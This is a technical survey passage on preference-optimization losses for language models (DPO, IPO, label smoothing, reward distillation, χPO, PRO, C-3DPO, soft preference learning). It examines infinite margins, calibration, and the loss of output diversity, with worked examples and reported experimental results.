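Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, note that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons can rise after one epoch. They attribute this to some comparisons being much rarer than others. In their example, three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the dataset compares option 1 with option 2 a thousand times but with option 3 only once.

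The thousand comparisons determine the first difference accurately. The single comparison favors option 1 with probability 0.73 and option 3 with probability 0.27, and either result makes the fitted difference infinite. So about a quarter of the time, the fitted rewards put a worthless option infinitely far ahead of the best one.

They also prove that for any dataset of $n > 500$ comparisons, there is a three-option problem in which the expected loss on new data becomes arbitrarily large with probability at least 0.09. In their construction, each comparison involves option 3 with probability $1/n$. Exactly one comparison involves option 3 about 37% of the time, and the less preferred option wins it in 27% of those cases, so the probability of both is about 0.10.

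Their remedy is to update the labels as well as the model. After each epoch, the algorithm replaces hard labels with softer ones based on the model's current predictions. A simple version shows why this stops the growth. Suppose that one pair's margin moves toward its label $y$ at speed $\kappa$, and the label moves toward the prediction at speed $\nu$:

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \kappa\,\big(y - \sigma(m)\big), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\nu\,\big(y - \sigma(m)\big).$$

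The two changes are proportional, so a margin that starts at 0 with a label of 1 always satisfies $m = (\kappa/\nu)(1-y)$. Both stop when $y = \sigma(m)$, which gives $(\nu/\kappa)\,m = \sigma(-m)$. This is the earlier equation for a pair with one vote and a ridge penalty of strength $\nu/\kappa$, so at a strength of 0.1 the margin again stops at 1.63. The same calculation works for any linear model trained from zero, so this version gives unanimous pairs a finite endpoint in such models. But the endpoint depends on where training starts and on the ratio of the two speeds, because no fixed loss defines it.

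In the three-option example, the ratio determines which option ends up ahead. If the single label wrongly favors option 3 and all rewards start at zero, a ratio of 0.1 leaves option 3 ahead of option 1 by 1.7, while a ratio of 4 leaves option 1 ahead by 0.3. At the higher ratio, the method works as Zhu and colleagues intend, learning from frequent comparisons and largely ignoring rare ones.

Zhu and colleagues report that iterative smoothing improved reward training in simulated problems of this kind and with neural networks. In most preference datasets, though, every pair is as rare as the comparison with option 3. At a ratio of 4, a pair with one label and two scores that no other pair uses would end at a preference probability of only 56%. A model can learn more than this only from features that many pairs share.

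### Soft labels for individual pairs

Label smoothing can use a different ε for each pair. Given a target probability $s$ for the winner, the loss is $-s\log\sigma(m) - (1-s)\log\sigma(-m)$, and its minimum is at $m = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive the same formula for DPO, with $s$ as the probability of each recorded label. They assume this probability is strictly between 0 and 1, which excludes unanimous pairs.

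Using the share of votes as the training target keeps the margin finite only when the votes are split. A 4-to-1 vote gives a margin of 1.39 and a 3-to-2 vote gives 0.41, but a 5-to-0 vote gives a target of 1 and an infinite margin. Adding $a$ votes to each side before taking the share makes the margin finite for unanimous pairs too.

An AI judge's probabilities are another possible target. They give a finite margin whenever the judge is less than 100% certain, but a model trained on an overconfident judge's probabilities learns to be overconfident too. A stated probability of 99.9% means a margin of 6.9, regardless of how many people would disagree. The judge's probability should therefore match how often people agree with it, which a developer can check on a sample with human votes. Asking the judge again with the responses swapped also reveals some uncertainty. If the verdict changes with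 the order, the soft label is 0.5.

Weighting pairs cannot replace softening their labels. Qu and colleagues show that weighting labels for A and labels for B differently shifts the optimum by the logarithm of the ratio of the weights. But if a pair's only label favors A, the loss contains only one of the weights, so the optimum stays infinite. It also stays infinite with the reliability weights of Huang and colleagues, whose method learns the weights by requiring the model's preferences to stay the same when a prompt is translated into Chinese and back.

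Target margins don't solve the problem either. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, replace $\sigma(m)$ in the loss with $\sigma(m - \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is larger for pairs on which the model is already confident. They interpret this as label smoothing that adapts to each pair, but that interpretation relies on an approximation for small changes in $\gamma$. The loss is still a logistic curve, shifted by $\gamma$, so it keeps falling as the margin grows.

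### Methods that correct suspicious labels

Several methods use the model itself to identify suspect labels. This can help with real errors, but it can also remove the conflicts between labels that keep the best fit finite.

During training, Liang and colleagues' method, ROPO, drops the pairs with the largest losses and reduces the weight of pairs whose labels contradict the model. A pair that the model ranks correctly keeps a positive weight at every margin, so its optimal margin is still infinite. Dropping the pairs that the model gets wrong also makes the remaining data easier to separate. The theory guarantees a minimum only because it assumes that the parameters are bounded.

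Luo and colleagues' method gives each pair a reliability weight $w$ and the likelihood

$$w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m).$$

This is the exact likelihood for flipped labels, with a separate flip rate for each pair. A penalty keeps $w$ at exactly 1 unless the model clearly contradicts the label. Strong contradiction can lower $w$ to 0, which reverses the label. Pairs that the model ranks correctly therefore train exactly as in DPO, with no finite optimum. If the method reversed every label that the model got wrong, the corrected data would be completely separated. Luo and colleagues note that down-weighting makes the margins larger at each refit, so they standardize the margins before updating the weights. In their theory and simulations, the fit is finite because of either a limit on parameter size or a small ridge penalty.

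They also prove a limit on what any such method can detect, since a sincere minority vote and a mistake look the same in ordinary preference data. Suppose we know the true preference probability for a pair, and that a reversed label is initially as likely as a correct one. The lowest possible error rate in telling the two apart from a single label is then the share of judges who prefer the less popular response, which is 20% for an 80–20 split. To find all the reversed labels among 20,000 pairs, the method would need margins of about 10, or nearly 99.996% agreement on each pair.

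Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, use three categories: a label can be correct, reversed, or attached to a pair with no clear winner. The algorithm compares each pair's margin with the recent average and assigns a weight to each category. It then mixes the DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and a loss of $\log(1+e^{|m|})$ for ties. When the margin is positive, the tie loss is identical to the reversed loss. The mixture is then label smoothing with

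$$\varepsilon_i = w_i\,(1 - q_i),$$

where $q_i$ is the weight for "correct" and $w_i$ is the strength of the correction. With these weights held fixed, every pair with a positive $\varepsilon_i$ has a finite optimum. If all margins doubled together, the standardized margins and hence the weights would stay about the same, so the limit should hold during training too. It is loosest for the pairs on which the model is already most confident, since their $\varepsilon_i$ is closest to zero. During the initial warm-up the method is plain DPO.

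In Luo and colleagues' experiment, both correction methods won about 54% of comparisons on average with 10% to 30% of labels reversed, a higher rate than DPO achieved on unreversed labels. Only PLC-DPO has a built-in limit on its margins, so the equal results suggest that the limit made little difference over two epochs.

It is less clear whether either method reliably identifies wrong labels. Luo and colleagues' weights flagged about 30% of the reversed labels, but between half and three quarters of all the labels flagged were correct. They also calculated that PLC-DPO gave "reversed" an average weight of about 0.11, whether or not the pair's label was correct. Cho and colleagues report better separation in a larger model with 20% of labels reversed, where the average weight for "reversed" was 0.47 on the altered pairs and 0.20 on the others. The two calculations used different models, and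 Luo and colleagues looked only at the end of training, when the model may already have fitted many of the wrong labels.

The tie weight is only weakly related to human disagreement. On MultiPref, it averaged 0.081 for pairs with unanimous judges, 0.090 for pairs with divided judges and 0.100 for pairs that most judges called a tie. These differences are statistically clear because there are so many pairs, but they are too small to show how confident the model should be about a particular pair.

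### Choosing ε

A suitable ε depends on how often judges disagree, which is different from how many labels are wrong. Suppose every pair splits judges 80 to 20. A second judge then disagrees with the recorded label 32% of the time, so the calibrated value of ε is 0.32. If ε were instead set to 0.2, the share of labels that favor the less popular response, the model would give each recorded winner a probability of 80% and still be overconfident.

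The starting value for ε is therefore $d$, the share of pairs on which two independent votes differ. A second vote on a random sample of pairs gives an estimate of $d$, provided the sample is drawn before any filter removes disagreements. If disagreement varies a lot between types of prompt, each type should have its own sample and its own ε.

If pairs have different numbers of votes, a soft label of $(k+a)/(n+2a)$ is a better choice than a fixed ε, with the same $a = d/(1-2d)$ as for a prior. For a single vote, this equals smoothing with ε = $d$. The formula is also the exact Bayesian estimate if the true vote shares follow a symmetric beta distribution, a common choice for modeling proportions.

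The starting value suits a model that can fit every label separately. If a model relies on shared features, conflicting labels already limit its margins, and smoothing shrinks them further. If a feature wins 80% of the time, ε = 0.32 reduces its fitted probability to 61%. Luo and colleagues' simulations show that this can increase error. With dozens of comparisons per parameter and 10% of labels reversed, conservative DPO had an error of 0.44, against 0.36 for plain DPO, even though they tuned ε on correct labels.

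It is therefore worth training with $d$ and several smaller values, including zero, and choosing the one with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. Those pairs need fresh votes from the same population of judges. If the best value is close to zero, conflicts between pairs probably already limit the margins in a run of that length, but the comparison needs to be repeated for a longer run.

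## Finite targets and added penalties for language models

Label smoothing stops the margin at a fixed value, but with a small β the policy can still move very far from the reference model. It also doesn't prevent the winner's probability from falling. Other methods change DPO's objective to limit the log-ratio gap directly, protect the winner's probability, or restrain the policy on responses outside the data, but few do all three.

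### IPO's finite target

Azar and colleagues derive IPO from the same KL-regularized objective as DPO, but with a bounded reward. The reward of a response $y$ is the probability $P(y)$ that it beats a response drawn at random from the distribution that produced the data. The exact solution has the usual form $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y)/\beta}$, so the log-ratio gap between two responses is $(P(y_w) - P(y_l))/\beta$.

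Suppose the data contain only A and B, equally often, and every judge prefers A. Let $P$ be a response's probability of beating a random opponent. Half the time A faces another copy of A, which counts as an even contest, and half the time it faces B and always wins. So $P(A)$ is 3/4, $P(B)$ is 1/4, and the best gap is $h = 1/(2\beta)$.

To learn this from recorded labels, Azar and colleagues enter each pair twice. With the winner listed first the target for $h$ is $1/\beta$, and with the loser listed first it is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

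$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(h - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\Big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 = \Big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \text{constant},$$

and the squared term on the right is the IPO loss. If the reference model is equally likely to produce A and B, the best policy has odds of about 1.65 to 1 at β = 1 and about 148 to 1 at β = 0.1. β therefore controls the policy even when the labels never conflict, as it did in the small experiments with three responses.

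The proof that this loss matches the objective requires both responses in a pair to be drawn independently from the same distribution. That condition fails when all the winning responses come from a strong model and all the losing ones from a weak model. The loss still has a finite target on such data, but the target no longer follows from the objective.

If a share $p$ of a pair's labels favors A, the best gap is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. An 80–20 split gives 0.3/β, and a single label for A gives 0.5/β. If judges would split 80–20 in favor of A but the pair has only that single label, the gap is therefore two thirds too large. Under DPO, the best gap for that label would be infinite. As with label smoothing, a hundred unanimous labels give the same best gap as one.

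The margin $\beta h$ at IPO's optimum is always 0.5, which corresponds to a preference probability of 62%. In *C-3DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore describe IPO as training on soft labels of 62% and 38%. They argue that the soft labels keep the optimum finite and that the squared loss isn't essential. Conservative DPO with ε = 0.38 does have the same optimum for this pair.

When pairs share responses, IPO's squared loss can reduce the gap between two responses after a label supporting their order is added. Suppose the labels are a over b and b over c, and β is 0.1. IPO puts a gap of 5 between neighbors and thus 10 between a and c. Adding the label a over c reduces that gap to 6.7, because the new label has its own target of 5. The odds of a over c fall from 22,000 to 1 to about 790 to 1. Fisch and colleagues prove this for rankings of any length.

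### What a fixed ratio leaves open

Like DPO's loss, IPO's depends only on the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, so both probabilities can fall by the same factor without changing the loss. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) object that IPO therefore doesn't keep the policy near the reference model.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that when the data don't cover every response, a policy can minimize the IPO loss exactly and still have a value of minus infinity under the KL-regularized objective. This happens because the KL term becomes infinite if a policy gives any probability to a response that the reference model never produces. Language models don't output exact zeros, so this is a worst case, but it rules out any general guarantee.

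### IPO and DPO in language models

In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) used DPO and IPO to train separate copies of a 770-million-parameter model to summarize forum posts. At regular intervals, Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared each copy's summaries with those of the starting model. The summaries improved at a similar rate under both losses at first. Their quality peaked after about 2,000 steps under both, then collapsed under DPO but stayed close to its best under IPO. In the last batch, the average log-ratio gap was 73 under DPO and 4.7 under IPO.

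A gap of 73 changes the odds by a factor of about 10³². Yet with DPO's β of 0.1, the margin is only 7.3, so the loss could still fall slightly. IPO's target restrained the average gap, but the gap still overshot it. Agarwal and colleagues used β = 0.5 and write the target as 1/β, which gives 2. Azar and colleagues' formula would give 1, so copying β from one paper to another can double the target.

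Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to curvature, or how sharply the loss bends. Under the squared loss, a policy whose loss is close to the minimum must have gaps close to the ones that minimize it. The logistic loss flattens out, so very different gaps produce almost the same loss. They estimate that the logistic loss has a curvature of 0.00066 at the end of training, compared with 2 for the squared loss.

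This is good evidence that a finite target can prevent a collapse, but it comes from one task and one small model. The probabilities of winners and losers also fell under IPO, though less than under DPO. IPO did not prevent over-optimization in the larger models that Rafailov and colleagues trained.

### Reward distillation

IPO gives every pair the same target, whether the loser is a decent answer or a string of random characters. Fisch and colleagues take the targets from a separate reward model instead. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, with $h$ now the gap between them, the loss is

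$$\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2) - \beta h\big)^2.$$

The loss is smallest when $\beta h = r(y_1) - r(y_2)$, so the policy's margin, scaled by β, equals the reward difference. If the reward model scores A 1.39 above B and 5 above the random characters, then at β = 1 the odds of A over B rise by a factor of 4, and the odds of A over the random characters rise by a factor of 148. IPO is the special case in which every winner scores half a point more than its loser.

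The loss doesn't use the preference label, so training can include any responses that the reward model can score. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the data covered every possible pair and the rewards were finite, the policy that minimizes the loss would also be optimal for the KL-regularized objective. No dataset comes close to covering every pair, but adding sampled responses constrains some of the probabilities that DPO does not.

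Their main experiment tests resistance to a misleading pattern in the labels. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of summaries and relabeled all the pairs with it. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs. From these pairs they selected training sets of 30,000 in which the longer summary won in 20%, 30%, and so on up to 80% of pairs. They trained policies on each set for 10,000 steps and measured the average reward the oracle gave the policies' summaries of new posts.

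One version used a single reward model trained on the same 30,000 pairs. Another used an ensemble of five, trained on subsets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. At each step, the ensemble version trained toward whichever reward model the policy already matched best, and it penalized the policy for moving away from the reference model.

When the longer summary won half the time or less, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and the ensemble generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, the single reward model did best. Without an artificial bias, the differences were small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the ensemble version beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, the single reward model in 65.6% and DPO in 64.2%. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while the single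 reward model won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

The ensemble's designers knew that length was the problem and varied it on purpose, an advantage that real projects may lack. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model did not improve results. Like Chowdhury and colleagues' sentiment test, the experiment is also weak evidence about overconfidence, because its oracle presumably never contradicts itself.

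### What keeps the reward model finite

Distillation moves the problem of infinite margins to the reward model. As in RLHF, the final policy then depends on when reward training stopped. *Suan* (2026) cites earlier evidence that underfitted reward models produce better policies.

Relying on where training happens to stop is an unreliable way to limit a reward model's confidence. A developer can instead train the model with label smoothing or a penalty on its score margins, and tune the strength of either on held-out votes. Another option is to multiply all the model's scores by one constant, chosen so that its confidence matches how often new judges agree.

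Rescaling needs some care because a reward model is usually more confident about the pairs it was trained on than about new ones, and Fisch and colleagues' single-model version uses the same pairs for both stages. Training two reward models on half the pairs each, then scoring each half with the model that wasn't trained on it, would avoid the inflated scores but leave less training data for each model.

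### Pessimistic DPO

Fisch and colleagues also propose a version of DPO without a reward model. It adds a forward KL divergence to the loss:

$$-\log\sigma(m) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big).$$

This divergence averages $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ over responses from the reference model, whereas the KL term in RLHF averages over responses from the policy. It becomes very large if the policy almost stops giving a response that the reference model often gives. They call the method pessimistic because it amounts to preparing for the worst of several reward functions that fit the data about equally well.

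Suppose A and B are the only responses, the reference model is equally likely to produce either, the only label favors A, and β is 1. The penalty acts like an extra γ/2 of a vote for each response, and the optimal odds of A over B are $1 + 2/\gamma$. At γ = 1 they are 3 to 1, the same as with Firth's half vote. In the summarization experiment, γ rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, which in this two-response example would allow odds of 20,001 to 1 at first and 201 to 1 at the end. The weak penalty may explain why pessimistic DPO did no better than distillation there.

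In their analysis, Fisch and colleagues compute the penalty only on the two responses in the pair and hold the winner's probability fixed. The best margin is then $\log(\beta/\gamma - 1)$, the same limit as label smoothing with ε = γ/β. Computed this way, the penalty protects the winner's probability but does not constrain responses outside the data, which would require samples from the reference model.

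Even with samples, the forward KL divergence penalizes new bad behavior only weakly. If a policy moves 10% of its probability to gibberish, every other response loses a tenth of its probability, and the divergence is only 0.11. If the reference model produced that gibberish once in a million responses, the reverse KL divergence used in RLHF would be about 1.06.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding such a term to DPO isn't enough in general to prevent over-optimization. The existing guarantees assume that the set of possible policies is convex, which is unrealistic for language models.

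### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues propose a different change to DPO, called χPO. Let $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. DPO's margin is $\beta(\log z_w - \log z_l)$. χPO replaces it with

$$\beta\big[(z_w + \log z_w) - (z_l + \log z_l)\big]$$

and clips the result to between −2R and 2R, where R is the assumed range of the true rewards. The extra $z$ corresponds to adding a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. That divergence grows with the average of $z$ itself, so large increases in probability cost much more. The best policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of roughly $1 + R/\beta$ at most, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under the KL penalty alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the two limits are 11 and 22,000.

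Without clipping, a single unanimous pair would still have no finite optimum, because $\log z_l$ can decrease without limit. Clipping makes the loss flat once the margin reaches 2R, so training stops increasing the margin there but doesn't reduce one that is already larger. In the example with two equally likely responses, β = 1 and R = 1, training stops raising A's probability at 74%. Under DPO, the same margin of 2 corresponds to 88%.

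The new margin also gives some protection against a fall in the winner's probability. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, χPO's margin at β = 1 is 2.89. Dividing both of the resulting probabilities by 100 would reduce that margin to 1.40 but leave DPO's unchanged. However, a further fall in the loser's probability can restore χPO's margin.

By the main theorem, the amount of data χPO needs to compete with a given policy depends on how well the reference model covers that policy. DPO's data requirement depends on how well the reference model covers every policy that training could reach. The bound for χPO still grows exponentially with R and assumes that the true rewards are finite.

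### Supervised terms and separate targets

A supervised term $-\lambda\log\pi(y_w|x)$ protects the winner because it grows without limit as the winner's probability falls to zero, but it doesn't bound the margin. On a single unanimous pair, both parts of the loss are lowest when the policy always produces the winner, so the supervised term makes the policy more deterministic. DPOP, as Asadi and colleagues describe it, reduces the margin inside the logistic function whenever the winner's probability falls below its reference value. This also protects the winner, but the loser's probability can still fall to zero.

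Jiang and colleagues apply the supervised term to the data that trained the reference model. They also replace the logistic loss with the winner's share of the pair's combined probability, which can't exceed 1. If A and B are the only responses and are equally common in the reference data, the optimal odds in favor of the preferred response are 2.4 to 1 at β = 1 and 20 to 1 at β = 0.1. The method doesn't require keeping a reference model in memory, and it covers responses outside the preference pairs to the extent that the reference data contain them.

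Cal-DPO sets separate targets for the winning and losing responses. Its loss, listed with those of DPO and IPO in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), adds two squared errors to a logistic term. The squared errors pull $\log z_w$ toward $1/(2\beta)$ and $\log z_l$ toward $-1/(2\beta)$. At β = 1, the logistic term pushes both values slightly past these targets, and the optimal gap between them for a unanimous pair is about 1.23. The margin is therefore finite, and the loss penalizes the winner for falling below its target, but every pair again has the same targets.

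### Restoring DPO's missing regularizer

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, split the DPO loss into a part that depends on the labels and a part that doesn't. For one pair, the split is

$$-\log\sigma(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}m + \Big[-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m)\Big].$$

The first term favors a larger margin at a constant rate of ½. The bracketed term is a regularizer that is lowest at a margin of zero, and its slope approaches ½ as the margin grows. The two slopes nearly cancel at large margins but never fully do, so DPO has no finite optimum here. Multiplying the regularizer by a factor α above 1 gives a finite optimum at $\sigma(m) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2\alpha}$, which is 75% for α = 2.

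The regularizer doesn't use labels, so it can include responses that nobody has judged. Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, combines all of these into one "hyper response", whose probability is 1 minus the total for the judged responses. The version for preference pairs in effect declares a tie between the hyper response and each judged one. In the sky example, the win graph then has arrows in both directions between the hyper response and each of A and B. This creates a path from B back to A, so Ford's condition holds.

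If each tie counts as one win for A and one for B, the margin of A over B is 1.06, which corresponds to a 74% probability that A is preferred. With β = 1 and a reference model that gives A 10%, B 10% and the rest 80%, the best policy gives A 16.5%, B 5.7% and the rest 77.8%. The loss now determines the absolute probabilities as well as the ratio of A to B.

That example makes the method look more effective than it is in practice, because real responses are far less likely than 10%. A typical winner in Sasaki and Sato's GPT-2 experiment had a log probability of about −247, so all other responses have a combined probability of nearly 100% whatever happens in training. PRO then keeps the winner and loser close to their reference probabilities but hardly constrains the rest. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that PRO can't distinguish between these other responses, but argue that most of them start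 out too unlikely to matter.

When a 6.9-billion-parameter model was trained on Anthropic's dialogues at β = 0.1, its win rate fell and its answers grew much longer under DPO, while win rate and answer length both stayed steady under PRO. On a 7-billion-parameter model, with the best β for each method, PRO scored 6.06 on the MT-Bench conversation test against DPO's 5.52, and 29.0 on the instruction-following test IFEval against DPO's 19.2. PRO scored slightly lower than DPO on ARC, a test of science questions (61.3 against 61.8).

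### Constraining the pair's total probability

Asadi and colleagues constrain the winner and loser together. One version of their method, C-3DPO, adds the penalty $\lambda(\log z_w + \log z_l)^2$ to the DPO loss. The penalty is zero when the winner's probability rises by the same factor by which the loser's falls, and large when both collapse. The gap can still grow without penalty until the winner's probability approaches 100%. A winner that starts with a log probability of −250 leaves room for a gap of 500, so this limit has no practical effect.

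The other version penalizes changes in the sum of the two probabilities. In the sky example, A could then rise to at most 20% and B could fall to zero, while the other responses would keep their combined 80%. This fixes the total probability of responses outside the data but does not limit the margin.

The logarithmic version did better in experiments. With λ = 0.0002, it scored higher on MT-Bench than DPO, DPOP and Cal-DPO at 7 billion parameters, and higher than DPO at 13 billion. Asadi and colleagues also noticed that raising the winner's probability doesn't always give the best model. The best results usually came with higher probabilities for some unseen responses, so protecting the winner's probability is useful mainly to guard against collapse.

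| Method | Limits the margin | Protects the winner | Constrains unseen responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Yes, at 0.5 | No | No |
| Reward distillation | Yes, at the reward difference | No | Only those added to the training pairs |
| Pessimistic DPO | Yes | Yes | Yes, with reference samples |
| χPO | Stops pushing at 2R | Partly | No |
| Supervised term on winners, DPOP | No | Yes | No |
| Cal-DPO | Yes | Yes | No |
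| PRO | Yes, if α is large enough | Yes | Total only |
| C-3DPO, logarithmic | Only very loosely | Yes | No |
| C-3DPO, sum | No | Yes | Total only |

### Costs and tuning

IPO needs no more compute than DPO and has one setting, β, which fixes the size of the gap. It is a reasonable first choice if overconfidence on the training pairs is the main worry. If winners still lose a lot of probability, PRO and C-3DPO can help without samples or a reward model, because they reuse the probabilities that DPO already computes. Each adds a setting to tune, which can greatly affect the results. When Guo and colleagues tested PRO using labels on single responses and discarded 99% of the desirable examples, its win rate was 6% at α = 2.5, 57% at α = 17.5 and 52% at α = 25.

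Distillation requires at least one reward model to score the training responses once, before policy training starts. The reward model can be larger than the policy because it isn't needed after scoring. Most of the work is checking that its scores have a sensible scale.

For pessimistic DPO, a developer can draw the reference samples once and reuse them. The KL penalty from RLHF needs fresh samples from the changing policy, and Guo and colleagues put sampling at 10 to 100 times slower than training, but fresh samples show where the policy's probability has moved. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also collects new preference labels on fresh samples. It analyzes a scheme that takes half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed exploratory distribution, and suggests collecting the most samples early, when coverage is poor,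 and again at the end, for precision. A fresh pair with one label is still unanimous, however, so this approach also needs a loss with a finite optimum.

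## What each remedy does to diversity and calibration

A policy can lose nearly all its variety even when the margin is finite. Suppose a remedy stops the margin at a 90% probability that a judge prefers A to B, or odds of 9 to 1. The log-ratio gap is the margin divided by β, so training multiplies the policy's odds of A over B by $9^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model is equally likely to produce either response, the policy produces A nine times as often as B at β = 1, and about 3.5 billion times as often at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the policy would practically never produce B, even if exactly 90% of judges prefer A and the fit is therefore perfectly calibrated.

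### The remedies on one pair

The table shows each method's optimum when starting from the same even reference. The preference probabilities are for β = 1. The last two columns show the probability after a very large number of votes on the pair.

| Method | One vote for A | Policy odds, β = 1 | Policy odds, β = 0.1 | Many votes, all for A | Many votes, 80% for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 100% | infinite | infinite | 100% | 80% |
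| Firth's method | 75% | 3 | 59,000 | 100% | 80% |
| Gaussian prior on the margin, strength 0.1 | 84% | 5.1 | 12 million | 100% | 80% |
| Gaussian prior on the log-ratio gap, strength 0.1 | 84% | 5.1 | 1.6 | 100% | 80% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 90% | 9 | 3.5 billion | 90% | 74% |
| IPO | 62% | 1.6 | 148 | 62% | 57% |
| Pessimistic DPO, γ = 1 | 75% | 3 | 1.2 | 75% | 65% |

A prior matters less as votes accumulate, so Firth's method and the Gaussian priors end up calibrated. Label smoothing, IPO and pessimistic DPO stay biased no matter how many people vote.

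At β = 0.1, the methods that limit only the margin still allow very large policy odds. The prior on the log-ratio gap and pessimistic DPO limit the policy itself. With these two methods, a smaller β keeps the policy closer to the reference, because β also scales how strongly the label pushes the policy. But they worsen preference calibration. At β = 0.1, both estimate about a 50% chance that a judge prefers A, even though the only vote was for A.

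With an even reference and any β below 1, a calibrated DPO margin makes the policy more one-sided than the judges are.

### A separate setting for diversity

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace this to the KL penalty, which combines two terms. One rewards entropy, and the other penalizes text that is unlikely under the reference model. Their method, soft preference learning, gives the entropy term its own coefficient α. The margin becomes

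$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)},$$

which is DPO's margin when α = β. If a share $p$ of judges prefers A, the best policy's odds of A over B are

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}\times\left(\text{reference odds}\right)^{\beta/\alpha}.$$

With α = 1 and an even reference, an 80–20 split among judges gives policy odds of 4 to 1 at every β. Slocum and colleagues illustrate DPO's loss of diversity with a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four options get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. Starting from an even reference, DPO's optimum at β = 0.1 would choose the most popular option 99.996% of the time. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1.

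*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) also aims to match the policy's output probabilities to the reward model's preferences. Matching only helps if those preferences are calibrated. If the reward model is 99.9% confident because of a single label, a policy that matches it will be overconfident too.

Soft preference learning also does not solve the separation problem. Its loss is still logistic, so the optimal margin for a pair with one label is still infinite. Combining α = 1 with label smoothing at ε = 0.1 would fix both problems for this pair, giving odds of 9 to 1 at every β.

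Raising α above β weakens the influence of the reference model. Suppose the reference model produces a fluent sentence a million times as often as a garbled one. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the second factor in the formula shrinks those odds to 4 to 1, and any further preference for the fluent sentence must come from the rewards. Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell when α was much larger than β, and that intermediate values worked best. They suggest noisy labels as one reason, since some sharpening toward the majority removes errors when labels are noisy.

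A chat experiment compared soft preference learning with DPO at higher sampling temperatures, which also make the output more varied. It used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's dialogues at β = 0.1, with 16 responses sampled for each of 500 prompts. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity on all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures. When prompted for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept reusing the same name, and raising its temperature to 1.4 produced many non-words.

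More variety also helped on difficult mathematics. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts each, soft preference learning beat DPO by 10% and needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. On easy and medium problems, DPO was better.

These gains don't show that the policies reproduced the judges' split, because the training data mostly have one label per pair. A larger α also makes the policy move less for any given margin, which would preserve diversity even if every margin were far too large.

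### Where training loses diversity

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the optimal policy can concentrate on one response even when rewards are fixed and finite. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the optimal policy produces the higher-reward one about $10^{43}$ times as often as the other. If two responses have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps their reference odds at every β, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common correct one.

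When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which response dominates. In one example, two good responses have rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the first is about 6.7 times as likely under the reference. The optimal policy gives the first response more probability when β is above 0.13, and the second more when β is below it.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both, ended up giving a single answer in all but one of the ordinary runs. The objective can't fully explain this, because its optimum keeps the reference model's odds between the two answers. Some of the collapse probably came from the training process, which reinforces an answer more often if the model happens to sample it more often.

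Their remedy adjusts the rewards so that all sufficiently good responses become equally likely at the optimum. The better of its two versions raised the average number of distinct kinds of answer in a chat experiment from 3.96 under a standard method to 4.62. A measure based on similarity of meaning stayed at 0.193, below the starting model's 0.220.

Most of the diversity loss can also happen before preference training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two lines of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Think line learned from the reasoning of two teacher models, and the Instruct line from a broader mix of sources. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage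 as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left | 38 | 34 |

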